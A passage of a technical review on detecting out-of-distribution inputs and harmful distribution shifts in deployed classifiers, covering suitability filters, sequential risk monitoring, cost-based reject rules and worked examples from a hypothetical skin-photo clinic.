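Guérin's position has also shifted. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) treats monitors for strange inputs and monitors for wrong answers as complementary. The paper's network finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks only the picture (its brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges), and the other compares the network's internal features with those from its correct detections.

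The network was wrong on about 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test pictures. Each monitor caught errors on about 4% of the pictures, but the picture monitor also rejected pictures the network had got right, 15.0% of the total, compared with 6.6% for the error monitor. When the team added medium Gaussian noise, the network failed on 60.0% of the pictures. The picture monitor caught all of these failures, while the error monitor caught failures on only 3.7% of the pictures. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the error monitor's dependence on the network, which the noise had disturbed.

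The picture monitor caught every failure by rejecting every picture, including the 40.0% that the network had handled correctly, so the result is weaker evidence for detecting strangeness than it looks. The monitor rejected practically everything in six of the 15 combinations of corruption type and strength. It was more selective with medium frosted blur, where the two monitors caught about the same share of failures (6.0 and 6.2 points out of 38.6) and the error monitor raised fewer false alarms. Dario and colleagues consider heavy rejection acceptable because such corruption is rare, but they also say that the monitors currently reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

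### The case for flagging strangeness

*COOkeD* (2025) follows the convention that only new classes count as OOD, because a classifier should be able to handle known classes that look different (covariate shift). *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends flagging some covariate-shifted inputs as OOD. A shift can make the task impossible even when the list of labels stays the same, and the system should then discard the prediction.

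Error scoring works badly for such inputs. A picture of a dog blurred beyond recognition normally keeps the label "dog", so if the classifier happens to answer "dog", the detector is marked wrong for flagging the picture. New classes don't cause this problem, because every answer to them counts as an error. Suppose the clinic's camera lens is so smeared that the classifier can only guess among its three labels. About a third of its answers will be right by luck, and error scoring will count a flag on any of those as a false alarm, even though the clinic would want every picture flagged.

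The same worry applies to less extreme inputs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, argue that test data alone cannot readily distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that relies on a coincidence in the data. They therefore redefine a picture as "out-of-model-scope" if the network has not detected enough of the features that matter for the task. To identify those features, they break a runway network's internal description of a picture into 512 components and sort these into content, such as runway edges, and style, such as haze. Under this definition, the system could discard a correct answer because the network had no good basis for it. Their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 components, although the test set was artificial and derived from the same collection as the training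 pictures.

The possibility that correct answers were lucky justifies flagging inputs on which the classifier does little better than guessing, but not a whole type of input that it handles well. The radar networks classified the plain simulated images correctly far too often for luck to explain it. They might still have relied on a feature that would be missing elsewhere, which is the concern of Valentin and colleagues, but measuring distance from the training data does not reveal this either.

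A more practical argument for testing by origin is that the photographs do not have to be relabelled for each model. Guérin and colleagues note that whether an input counts as OOD depends only on the task and the training data. When the company updates its classifier, the list of OOD photographs stays valid, while the list of errors has to be made again. That takes little work if the correct labels are already known, but a lot if a dermatologist has to supply them. Anyone can record that a photograph came from a new camera. The company would still have to rerun the test after each update, because most detectors use the classifier's features or outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that some detectors almost fail on one network and come first on another.

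Detecting strange inputs is also useful for more than deciding whether to trust one answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes OOD detection as a way to notice changes in the incoming data as a whole. Developers can then retrain the model and the detector, and revise the documented argument that the system is safe. For example, they would want to know about a steady rise in photographs from new cameras, even while the classifier still got them right.

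### When every error counts as one

Testing whether a detector catches wrong answers is closer to what the clinic needs than testing whether it catches inputs from a different source, but it still ignores how much each error matters. Zhu and colleagues calculate their detection error rate by adding misses and false alarms and dividing by the number of inputs. Dario and colleagues report misses and false alarms separately, which is more useful, but they count a slightly inaccurate runway box the same as a runway the network failed to find.

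Even deciding what counts as an error can require a judgment about how the network will be used. The runway team accepted a predicted box only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 0.7 of the total area the two covered, whereas most applications use 0.5. The stricter threshold suits a landing aircraft, and it changes which pictures are in the network's scope.

The clinic's ten photographs show how misleading an unweighted count can be. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector flags only the tattoo and the table top, raising no false alarms but missing two errors, the eczema and the melanoma that the classifier called a mole. With a threshold of 0.28, it flags six photographs, catching all four errors but raising two false alarms, on a harmless mole and a wart. Both thresholds give a detection error rate of 20%, but at 0.75 the clinic sends a patient with melanoma home, while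 at 0.28 a member of staff has to look at four more photographs.

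## How much loss of performance is acceptable, and can it be tested without labels?

A clinic that has to weigh the risk of sending a melanoma patient home against the work of checking four more photographs needs to know how much error it can tolerate. It can define that limit in several ways, and the same data can satisfy one definition but not another.

### Four forms of limit

The simplest limit is an absolute floor. If A_user is the classifier's accuracy on the user's own data, a floor *a* requires

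A_user ≥ a

With a = 0.80, the clinic accepts the classifier if it labels at least 80% of photographs correctly, regardless of the accuracy the company measured before the sale.

A margin ties the limit to A_test, the accuracy that the provider measured on labelled test data:

A_user ≥ A_test − m

If the company measured 90% accuracy and the clinic allows a margin of five percentage points, 85% is enough. The same margin allows a larger relative increase in errors for a good classifier than for a poor one. An error rate of 5% could double, while one of 40% could rise only to 45%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also allow a relative limit, which lets the error rate grow by a fixed fraction of its original value. With a fraction of 0.2, an error rate of 5% may rise to 6%, and one of 40% to 48%.

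A ceiling on expected cost takes into account which errors the classifier makes:

average cost per input ≤ c

Suppose the clinic assigns a loss of 100 to a missed melanoma and 1 to any other error. In March, the classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 photographs, and five of them are missed melanomas. The average loss per photograph is (5 × 100 + 95 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.595. In April, 20 of the 100 errors are missed melanomas, and the average loss is 2.08. If the clinic accepts an average loss of at most 1, April's performance is unacceptable, although accuracy was 90% in both months.

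Finally, the user can set a separate limit for each class or group *g*:

A_g ≥ a_g for every g

In practice, a classifier can meet one of these limits and miss another on the same data. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, trained a classifier to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use, then measured its accuracy by region and year. Its accuracy on images of the Americas from 2016 was 57.2%, which meets a floor of 55%. But it had scored 63.1% on earlier images of the Americas, so the drop exceeds a margin of five points. The drop would be within that margin if the baseline were the classifier's 60.7% accuracy on earlier images from all regions. On images of Asia from 2017, its accuracy was 59.5%, which misses a floor of 60% but meets any margin, because it is no worse than the 59.4% on earlier Asian images.

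The same researchers trained another classifier to recognise toxic online comments. Its accuracy on test comments that mention a demographic group averages 86.8%, weighted by the number of comments, which meets a floor of 85%. But it fails to meet a floor of 80% for each group, because its accuracy is 78.4% on comments that mention Black people, 79.8% on those that mention LGBTQ people and 79.9% on those that mention white people.

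### A single photograph has no accuracy rate

All of these limits apply to sets of inputs. The classifier is either right or wrong about a single photograph, so one photograph can't show whether its accuracy is five points lower than in testing. But a detector has to decide about one photograph at a time, as Guérin and colleagues objected.

The right decision about a set of inputs can be wrong for individual inputs in it. A set of a thousand photographs may meet an accuracy floor of 80% even if 50 of them show table tops, but the clinic would still want the detector to stop those 50. The classifier may also answer most photographs correctly in a set that falls below the floor. Deciding which individual inputs to reject requires a separate calculation, based on the harm from errors and the effort of human review. To judge a set from scores for individual inputs, someone has to combine the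 scores and decide how much uncertainty to accept.

### How drug trials justify a margin

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a treatment that may be slightly worse than the existing one but has another advantage, such as fewer side effects. They run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new treatment is worse by more than a margin they set beforehand.

Suppose the established drug cures 80% of patients, and earlier trials showed that it cures at least 20 points more than a placebo does. With a margin of 25 points, a new drug could pass while curing fewer people than the placebo, so the margin can be at most 20 points. The researchers then decide how much of this benefit patients could reasonably give up in exchange for fewer side effects. If they decide on half, the margin is 10 points.

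The 20-point benefit comes from evidence, but giving up half of it is a clinical judgment that other doctors can dispute. The ten-point margin also depends on the old drug still working as well as it did in the earlier trials. If the drug is an antibiotic and bacteria have become resistant to it, its real benefit may be only eight points, and a useless new drug would fall within the margin.

The clinic could reason the same way, replacing the placebo with whatever it would do without the classifier. If its nurses sort 75% of photographs correctly on their own and the classifier scored 87% in testing, a loss of more than 12 points would make the classifier less accurate than the nurses. How much of that 12-point margin the clinic can accept losing depends on the classifier's other benefits, such as faster answers. The clinic should also test the nurses on the new photographs, since a bad camera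 may make their work harder too.

The machine-learning papers on this subject rarely justify a margin in this way. Podkopaev and Ramdas treat a loss of five points as significant in some experiments and ten in another, and Pouget and colleagues set the margin to zero in their main tests. These choices are reasonable for trying out a method, but they don't help the clinic choose its own margin.

A narrower margin also takes more labelled photographs to test. Suppose the classifier is 85% accurate on both the company's test photographs and the clinic's. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point loss at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 630 labelled photographs from each source. For a two-point loss, they would need about 3,900 from each. A dermatologist would have to label the clinic's photographs, so a test without labels is attractive.

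### The suitability filter

Pouget and colleagues adapted the non-inferiority test for a user who has no labels. The provider keeps two labelled data sets out of training, one to test the classifier and the other to build the filter. The user supplies a representative sample of unlabelled inputs and a margin *m*.

For each input, the filter calculates 12 signals from the classifier's output. They include the largest softmax probability, the gap between the two highest raw scores, and the entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many labels. OOD detectors also use some of these signals as suspicion scores.

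A correctness estimator then turns the signals into a probability that the classifier's answer is right:

p(x) = σ(w · s(x) + b)

Here s(x) is the list of signals for input x, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Pouget and colleagues fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on the second labelled set, where they know which of the classifier's answers were right. If the estimator works, the classifier should be right on about 90% of the inputs where p(x) is 0.9, and the average of p(x) over a whole set should equal the accuracy on that set.

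The filter calculates this average for the user's sample (μ_user) and for the test set (μ_test). It uses estimates even for the test set, where the true answers are available. If the estimates are too optimistic by the same amount on both sets, the errors cancel.

The last step is a statistical test. Its null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data contradict it, is that the classifier is worse on the user's data by more than the margin:

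H₀: μ_user < μ_test − m

Pouget and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which allows the two samples to differ in size and spread:

t = (μ_user + m − μ_test) / √(s²_user / n_user + s²_test / n_test)

In this formula, s² is the variance of the estimates in each sample and *n* is the number of inputs. A large *t* is evidence against the null hypothesis.

Suppose the company has 1,000 test photographs with an average estimate of 0.86, and the clinic sends 400 with an average of 0.83. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.20 in both samples, and the margin is 0.05. Then *t* = 0.02 / 0.0118 = 1.69, just above the 1.65 needed at the 5% level, so the filter returns "suitable". If the clinic had sent only 100 photographs with the same average, *t* would be 0.95 and the filter would return "inconclusive".

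The filter has no output for "unsuitable". An "inconclusive" result may mean that the classifier is too inaccurate or that the sample is too small, and a user who gets this result can send more data. A user who decides to use the classifier anyway does so without the test's support.

### Results on satellite images, cells and comments

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three data sets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world changes in data. They used the satellite images, the online comments, and microscope pictures of human cells that had received one of 1,139 genetic treatments. With a margin of zero, the correct answer was "suitable" only if the classifier did at least as well on the user's data as on the test data.

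On satellite images from later years than the training data, 91.9% of the filter's answers were correct. A program that always returned "inconclusive" would have scored nearly 75%, because there were almost three times as many unsuitable cases as suitable ones. The error rate on unsuitable cases is more useful. The filter wrongly returned "suitable" in 1.8% of them, below the 5% that the test allows. The rate was 3.1% for new batches of cell pictures, which were an easier test because accuracy varied so much between cell types, from 2% to 50%.

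Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy was more than three points lower on the user's data than on the test data, and the filter never returned "suitable". Its wrong "suitable" answers came from smaller drops. The filter often returned "inconclusive" even when the classifier was up to three points more accurate on the user's data, and it returned "suitable" every time only when the improvement was more than six points.

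The 29,000 experiments combine 46 user samples with many splits of the earlier data and three copies of the classifier, so they are not independent trials of the filter. Some of the samples also overlap, since the European images from 2016 are included in the sample for Europe in all years. Detecting every drop above three points is still a good result, but it covers only a few dozen kinds of change in one collection.

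### When the estimates stop matching the accuracy

The filter depends on calibration, which means that the estimated probabilities match how often the classifier is right. The estimator learned this relationship on the provider's data, and it may not hold on the user's. Pouget and colleagues measure the error as Δ, the average estimate minus the true accuracy, and correct the margin:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user

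Suppose the margin is five points, and the performance estimates are right on average for the test set but three points too high for the clinic's photographs. The estimated loss is then three points too small, so the margin has to be reduced to two points. Without this correction, a true loss of almost eight points could pass the filter.

On satellite images, the accuracy estimates were about right on average for the test data but often too high for the user's data. The error tended to grow as the classifier got worse, though more slowly than accuracy fell. Pouget and colleagues did not correct for this error in their main experiments, but the filter still did well because the error seldom hid the drop in accuracy.

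This helps much less when the user's margin is above zero. Suppose accuracy falls by ten points, but the estimates are five points too high, so the filter measures a drop of only five. It correctly withholds approval if the margin is zero, but if the margin is six it may approve the model even though the user had ruled out a ten-point loss. Pouget and colleagues saw something like this in a smaller experiment with a margin of five points, where poor calibration raised the rate of wrong "suitable" answers. The strong results therefore come from the setting where calibration matters least, and users who can accept some degradation have weaker evidence.

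Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the filter cannot guarantee any limit on wrong approvals without some knowledge of Δ_user. To find it, they suggest that the provider regularly collect a small labelled sample from a user. But a small sample might not be enough. If the estimate for a typical image is off by about 0.4, which is plausible when each answer is either right or wrong, 200 labels would determine Δ_user only to within about five points either way, which is as wide as many margins.

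The filter's accuracy also depends on which signals it uses. A filter that used only the energy score, which summarises all the raw scores in one number, did about as well as one that used all 12 signals. A filter that used only the standard deviation of the raw scores wrongly returned "suitable" in 81% of the unsuitable cases with later satellite images. Anyone building a filter for another classifier would need labelled data to find out which signals work well.

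Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for average accuracy under covariate shift. They exclude changes in how common each class is from its scope, and they advise against relying on it where every answer has to be good. The filter also assumes that users send representative data, so a sample of only the clearest photographs would make the classifier look better than it is.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

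Podkopaev and Ramdas start from the opposite null hypothesis. They assume that the classifier is still within the user's tolerance ε, and raise an alarm only when labelled data show otherwise:

H₀: R_user ≤ R_test + ε

R is the average of any loss with a fixed maximum, so it can be an error rate or a cost. The user can also replace the right-hand side with an absolute limit.

Suppose a classifier misclassified 10% of 1,000 labelled test inputs. Its true error rate could be higher, perhaps 12.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm goes off when the lowest plausible error rate on the user's data exceeds 17.5%.

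An ordinary confidence bound is unsuitable here because it holds only for a check at a time fixed in advance. If someone recalculates it after every new label, the chance that it fails at least once keeps growing. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which are bounds with a chosen probability of holding at all times. The user can check as often as they like, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm, meaning an alarm while the loss is within the tolerance, will not exceed the limit.

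In one experiment, a small network was trained on handwritten digits and then tested on altered ones, with the tolerated loss of performance set at ten points. Moving the digits within the frame was the only change that was consistently harmful, although a person would probably find it the mildest. A user who judged the danger by how strange the images looked would have worried about the wrong ones.

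The choice of null hypothesis matters most when data are scarce. If the clinic has only 20 labelled photographs, a non-inferiority test will probably be inconclusive, which gives the clinic no grounds to start using the classifier. A harmful-shift test will probably raise no alarm, which lets a clinic already using the classifier continue. The non-inferiority test therefore suits the decision to start using a classifier, and the harmful-shift test suits the decision to stop. A company cannot use the absence of an alarm in a harmful-shift test as proof that its product is ready.

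When the data keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average loss since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance can hide a recent failure. If a classifier makes 5% errors on 10,000 photographs and then 25% on all later ones, the average takes about 3,300 more photographs to reach 10%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead presents a method for detecting the change itself. The method's expected delay is shorter when the average loss increases more.

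### Replacing the labels

All of this requires true labels, even if they arrive late. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose a test that needs no labels for the new inputs. They train extra classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its training data but disagree with it on as many new inputs as possible. Agreeing on one more training example counts for more than disagreeing on every new input. If the extra classifiers can still disagree often, the training data did not determine how to classify the new inputs, and the deployed classifier may be wrong about them.

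Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times with ordinary inputs and set the threshold at the level of disagreement that only 5% of those runs exceed. One version of the test detected the change in 97% of trials with ten microscope slides from a new hospital. It detected the change to a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 pictures less often, in 37% of trials with ten pictures and 83% with 50.

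The test does not let users set an acceptable loss of performance. It can show that the new data differ in a way that might harm the classifier, but not whether the loss is two points or twenty. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test could keep a model out of a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data, leaving those patients with worse care. A user with a stated tolerance would need an estimate of the actual loss before deciding whether to use the model.

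In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) keep the tolerance for some loss of performance. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input, then count the inputs whose predicted error exceeds a threshold. The second model doesn't have to predict errors accurately, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones.

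Amoukou and colleagues' guarantee against false alarms holds only if the share of inputs with high predicted error but low true error does not rise above its original level. A new camera could break this condition if it raised the predicted error on every photograph while the classifier still got them right. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, but a user without labels could not check for them.

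They also tested the method on US census data. They trained a model for each state to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years, and counted any increase in error as harmful. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected 1% when applied directly to the predicted errors. The new method is clearly better, but its user would still miss about half of the harmful changes.

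Some losses of performance cannot be detected from the inputs. If dermatologists redefine a category, some of the classifier's answers become wrong even though the clinic's photographs stay the same. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore limit their claims to covariate shift, the only kind of shift they consider identifiable without labels. Even then, a method has to assume that its substitute for the labels still tracks the classifier's errors on the new data.

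A few labels make this assumption unnecessary. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most of the new inputs and use a small set of true labels to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

estimated loss = loss by model labels on the unlabelled inputs + (true loss − loss by model labels) on the labelled inputs

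Suppose the error rate on 1,500 unlabelled photographs is 12% when measured against the other model's labels. On 100 photographs with true labels, the error rate is 15%, but the other model's labels give 11%. Adding the four-point difference to 12% gives an estimate of 16%. The estimate stays unbiased even if the other model is poor, though it becomes less precise.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 pictures with gradually increasing noise. At each step, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures. The average loss passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled pictures did so at about step 800. A monitor without any labels raised no alarm. The unlabelled pictures therefore cut the number of labels needed after the loss passed the limit from about 200 to about 160, which is useful but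 modest. The default settings allow a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a user who wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer for a real one.

In a similar experiment with a question-answering language model, using a better labelling model triggered the alarm earlier, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with about step 509 with a small open model.

### Robots that can measure their own failures

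It is often quickly clear whether a robot has succeeded. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses this to define a new environment as out-of-distribution only if the robot's expected performance there is worse than in its training environments. A change of lighting that does not affect the task should not trigger an alarm.

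They first train the robot with a method that also gives an upper bound on its expected cost in the training environments. For a robot arm that learned to pick up 500 simulated mugs, with a cost of 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, the bound was 0.10 and held with 99% confidence. After *n* trials with new objects, one of their two detectors declares the environment OOD if

average cost > 0.10 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

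The last term allows for bad luck. With δ = 0.04, which brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the right-hand side is 0.83 after three trials and 0.28 after 50. Three failures out of three are therefore enough to raise the alarm, but detecting a moderate increase in failures takes many more trials. When Farid and colleagues switched the real arm from mugs to bowls, they detected the change after three bowls.

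Their detectors can also indicate that the robot's expected performance is no worse than in training, or return "unknown". The robot's owner can therefore confirm that performance has held up before relying on the robot, as with the suitability filter, and get a warning when it hasn't, as with a harmful-shift test. In simulations with a drone, environments close to the boundary often produced "unknown". Users set the acceptable rate for each kind of error, and lower rates produce more "unknown" results.

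Farid and colleagues set no tolerance, so any increase in expected cost counts as OOD, though a user could add a tolerance to the bound. Their main assumption is that the robot can measure its cost after each trial. This is easy for a gripper, and the drone can do it without crashing by recording how close it came to an obstacle. The clinic's classifier has no such sensor, and a missed melanoma may not be discovered for months.

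### A whole performance curve from one image

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, tried to estimate a detector's performance from a single unlabelled image. Their detector draws boxes around people in photographs and is not an OOD detector, but its users face a similar choice of threshold. At a low threshold, it finds more people but also draws more boxes with nobody in them.

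Becker and colleagues applied 17 kinds of damage to labelled photographs, including blur, fog and compression. For each kind, they measured how many people the program found and how many false boxes it drew at every threshold. They trained a small network to predict these curves from the program's internal features for one image. The prediction describes the program's general performance on images in that condition, so it can't be used to check whether the boxes in that image are right.

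The curves let different users apply their own limits to the same prediction. One user can choose the threshold that finds the most people with at most one false box per image, while another can choose the one that best balances finding people and avoiding false boxes. The threshold with the best balance was about 0.27 for clean photographs but 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones, so a threshold tuned on clean images would have worked poorly in some conditions.

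The network predicted the curve of precision (the share of boxes that contain a person) against recall (the share of people found) with an average error of 0.054, compared with 0.128 when the average curve was used for every image. Using the network to choose a threshold for each image raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.641 with the fixed threshold to 0.660. The best possible threshold for each kind of damage would have given 0.662. A simple lookup that was given the kind of damage did just as well as the network. The network's advantage appeared mainly with combinations of damage that were absent from its training data.

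This method offers no guarantee like those of Podkopaev and Ramdas or Farid and colleagues, and it assumes that conditions in use resemble the ones Becker and colleagues created. All 17 kinds of damage change how a photograph looks but leave the people in the same places. A camera mounted at an unfamiliar angle could change the program's performance in ways that the network's training did not cover.

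## How do the costs of errors decide which inputs to reject?

The clinic can use a limit on accuracy over a whole data set to decide whether to keep its classifier, but not to decide what to do with the next photograph. For that, it has to compare the loss it expects if the classifier answers with the loss if a member of staff looks instead. Chow worked out how to make this comparison in papers from 1957 and 1970, and most later rules build on his.

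### Chow's rule

Chow's rule rejects an input when the expected loss from answering is greater than the cost of rejecting. If every wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs e₁, the rule is

reject x if 1 − max p(y | x) > e₁

Here p(y | x) is the probability that input x has label y, so the left-hand side is the chance that the most probable label is wrong. The softmax score of the oldest OOD detector estimates this chance, so any threshold on it implies how much worse a wrong label is than a review. The clinic's threshold of 0.50 is right if a wrong label is twice as bad as a review. If a wrong label is five times as bad, the threshold should be 0.20, and the detector flags seven of the ten photographs instead of four. Both thresholds are right only if the softmax probabilities are accurate, and networks are often overconfident.

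Wrong labels rarely all cost the same. A more general version of the rule uses r(x), the expected loss of the cheapest answer:

r(x) = min over ŷ of Σ p(y | x) · ℓ(y, ŷ)

The sum runs over the possible true labels y, and ℓ(y, ŷ) is the loss from answering ŷ when the truth is y. The rule rejects x if r(x) > e₁.

Suppose again that a missed melanoma has a loss of 100 and any other error a loss of 1. One photograph has a probability of 0.90 of showing a mole, 0.07 a wart and 0.03 a melanoma. Answering "mole" has an expected loss of 0.07 + 3.00 = 3.07, while "melanoma" has the lowest expected loss, 0.97. Another photograph has a probability of 0.60 of showing a mole and 0.40 a wart, so answering "mole" has an expected loss of 0.40. If a review has a loss of 0.50, the clinic should review the first photograph and let the classifier label the second. The softmax score instead ranks the second as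 more doubtful (0.40, against 0.10 for the first). Unequal losses can therefore change which input is more doubtful even when every photograph belongs to a known class.

### Adding inputs from elsewhere

Chow's rule has no place for eczema or table tops, because it assumes that every input has one of the listed labels. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend it to a stream in which a share π of the inputs is out-of-distribution. The user sets three costs besides the loss for wrong labels:

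- e₁ is the cost of rejecting an in-distribution input.
- e₂ is the cost of answering an OOD input.
- e₃ is the cost of rejecting an OOD input, and must be less than e₂.

The cost e₃ need not be zero, since a member of staff still has to look at the photograph of the table top.

Let p_in(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs at x, which measures how common inputs like x are among them, and let p_out(x) be the same for OOD inputs. Weighting each cost by how often it arises at x gives

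loss from answering = (1 − π) · p_in(x) · r(x) + π · p_out(x) · e₂

loss from rejecting = (1 − π) · p_in(x) · e₁ + π · p_out(x) · e₃

Rejecting is better when the first line is larger than the second. Collecting the OOD terms on one side and dividing everything by (1 − π) · p_in(x) turns this condition into

r(x) + (e₂ − e₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > e₁

where g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x) is the density ratio. If g(x) is 10, inputs like x are ten times as common among OOD inputs as among ordinary ones. Multiplying g(x) by π/(1 − π) gives the odds that x is OOD. The rule therefore adds the risk of a wrong label to the odds that no label is right, with the odds weighted by how much a rejection would save.

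If π is zero, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule. If ordinary inputs never look like x, then g(x) is infinite and the rule always rejects x. The best label for an accepted input is the same with or without OOD inputs, so the company does not have to train a new classifier for each clinic's mix of strange photographs.

### Two inputs and two clinics

An invented example shows the effect of the weight on g. Input 1 is an ambiguous photograph of a familiar kind, with r = 0.20 and g = 0.5. Input 2 gets a high-confidence prediction from the classifier but is of a kind more common among OOD photographs, with r = 0.02 and g = 10.

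| | r | g | Score with weight 0.01 | Score with weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| Input 2 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Input 1 is more suspicious than input 2 at a weight of 0.01 but less suspicious at 0.05. The order changes at a weight of about 0.019.

Ordinary differences between users can produce these weights. Suppose a village clinic receives one OOD photograph for every 100 ordinary ones, and answering it does as much extra harm as one wrong label. The weight is then 1 × 1/100 = 0.01. A city clinic receives the same mix, but answering an OOD photograph there does five times as much extra harm, perhaps because nobody sees the patient afterwards, so its weight is 0.05. The village clinic's weight would also rise to 0.05 if it received five OOD photographs for every 100 ordinary ones and the harm from each error stayed the same.

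If each clinic has time to review only one of the two photographs, the village clinic should review input 1 and the city clinic should review input 2. Changing the threshold cannot give both clinics what they need, because if a score ranks input 1 above input 2, every threshold that flags input 2 also flags input 1.

If one photograph has both a higher r and a higher g than another, it is more suspicious at any positive weight, so users with different costs rank the pair the same way. Costs can change the order only when one photograph is more ambiguous (higher r) and the other is stranger (higher g). How much costs matter therefore depends on how often such pairs occur in the user's data.

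### When one score is enough

The conflict disappears if the user cares only about telling the two distributions apart. With r left out, the rule becomes

reject x if g(x) > e₁ · (1 − π) / ((e₂ − e₃) · π)

With e₁ = 0.20, the village clinic rejects any input with a density ratio above 20, and the city clinic rejects any input with a ratio above 4. The village clinic accepts both inputs and the city clinic rejects input 2, but both clinics rank the inputs in the same order.

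Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the density ratio is the best score whether the user weighs the two kinds of detection error or limits one of them. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) implies that, for any share of ordinary inputs a user is willing to flag, no score catches more OOD inputs than the density ratio, so the user's requirements change only the threshold. The paper adds that the best score changes once detection has to serve the classifier's own task.

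*Removable Defects* (2026) similarly describes the threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", applying Chow's rule to a system that must decide whether to act on a task or pass it on. The same detector should raise the alarm more readily when a miss would do more harm. The paper also argues that caution is not very demanding, because the resources needed for detection grow only with the logarithm of that harm. That estimate relies on a theorem about repeated observations, but a clinic with one photograph of a patient cannot make repeated observations unless it asks for more photographs.

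This is the best theoretical case for ranking detectors by a single score, but it holds only if all users receive the same kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The density ratio depends on p_out, the distribution of OOD inputs, which varies between users. For example, a clinic that receives many photos of tattoos and one that receives many accidental photos of furniture have different density ratios, even with the same classifier and the same error costs.

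### A higher AUROC with more errors

Franc and colleagues built a small artificial problem in which every density is known, so they could compare ideal scores without estimation error. Each ordinary input is a number drawn from one of three overlapping bell curves, centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the classifier has to identify which curve it came from. The OOD inputs come from a much narrower bell curve, also centred on 3.

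The OOD inputs therefore lie where the classifier is most accurate. Near 3, it mislabels only about 9% of ordinary inputs, but OOD inputs are about five times as dense as ordinary ones. Near 0, halfway between two classes, it mislabels about half of the ordinary inputs, and OOD inputs almost never occur.

Franc and colleagues required each method to accept at least 70% of ordinary inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. They then measured each method's selective risk, here its error rate on the ordinary inputs it accepted.

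| Method | Score | AUROC | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | g only | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| B | r + 0.2 · g | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| C | r only | 0.76 | Cannot meet both limits |
| D | r and g, with the weight chosen to suit the limits | 0.88 | 13.3% |

Method A is the perfect OOD detector for this problem, yet it leaves more errors than B, whose AUROC is lower. A uses up its rejections on inputs near 3 and accepts doubtful inputs near 0. Method C rejects the doubtful inputs near 0 but accepts too many OOD inputs near 3. OSCR, a less common summary score that accounts for the classifier's accuracy, makes the opposite mistake to AUROC and ranks C above A and B.

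A and B differ by only 14 errors per 1,000 accepted ordinary inputs, and Franc and colleagues chose the problem to bring out the conflict. The example proves that a higher AUROC can come with more errors, but not that this is common. A similar conflict appeared in one of their tests on real images of handwritten digits, where the existing detector with the highest AUROC had about 14 times the selective risk of the softmax baseline, although both risks were below 0.2%.

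Method D has two scores, r and g, so a provider could supply both and let each user choose how to weight them. This would work for the village and city clinics, which differ only in how they value OOD inputs. Users who also disagree about how bad it is to miss a melanoma would need the probability of every label, because r depends on that judgment.

Method C is the ideal form of the softmax baseline, and it can also fail when the data don't follow bell curves. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can rank new classes in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a photograph shows eczema with probability 0.90, a mole with 0.08, and a wart or a melanoma with 0.01 each. The classifier has no label for eczema, so it rescales the other three probabilities to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. A second photograph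 certainly shows one of the three known conditions, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The softmax baseline gives the second photograph a higher suspicion score (0.40 against 0.20), although the first almost certainly shows eczema.

This proof shows only what can happen, and the softmax baseline performed well in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. But a clinic cannot tell from the softmax score alone whether its own case is like the one in the proof or the ones in the experiments.

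### Costs the formula leaves out

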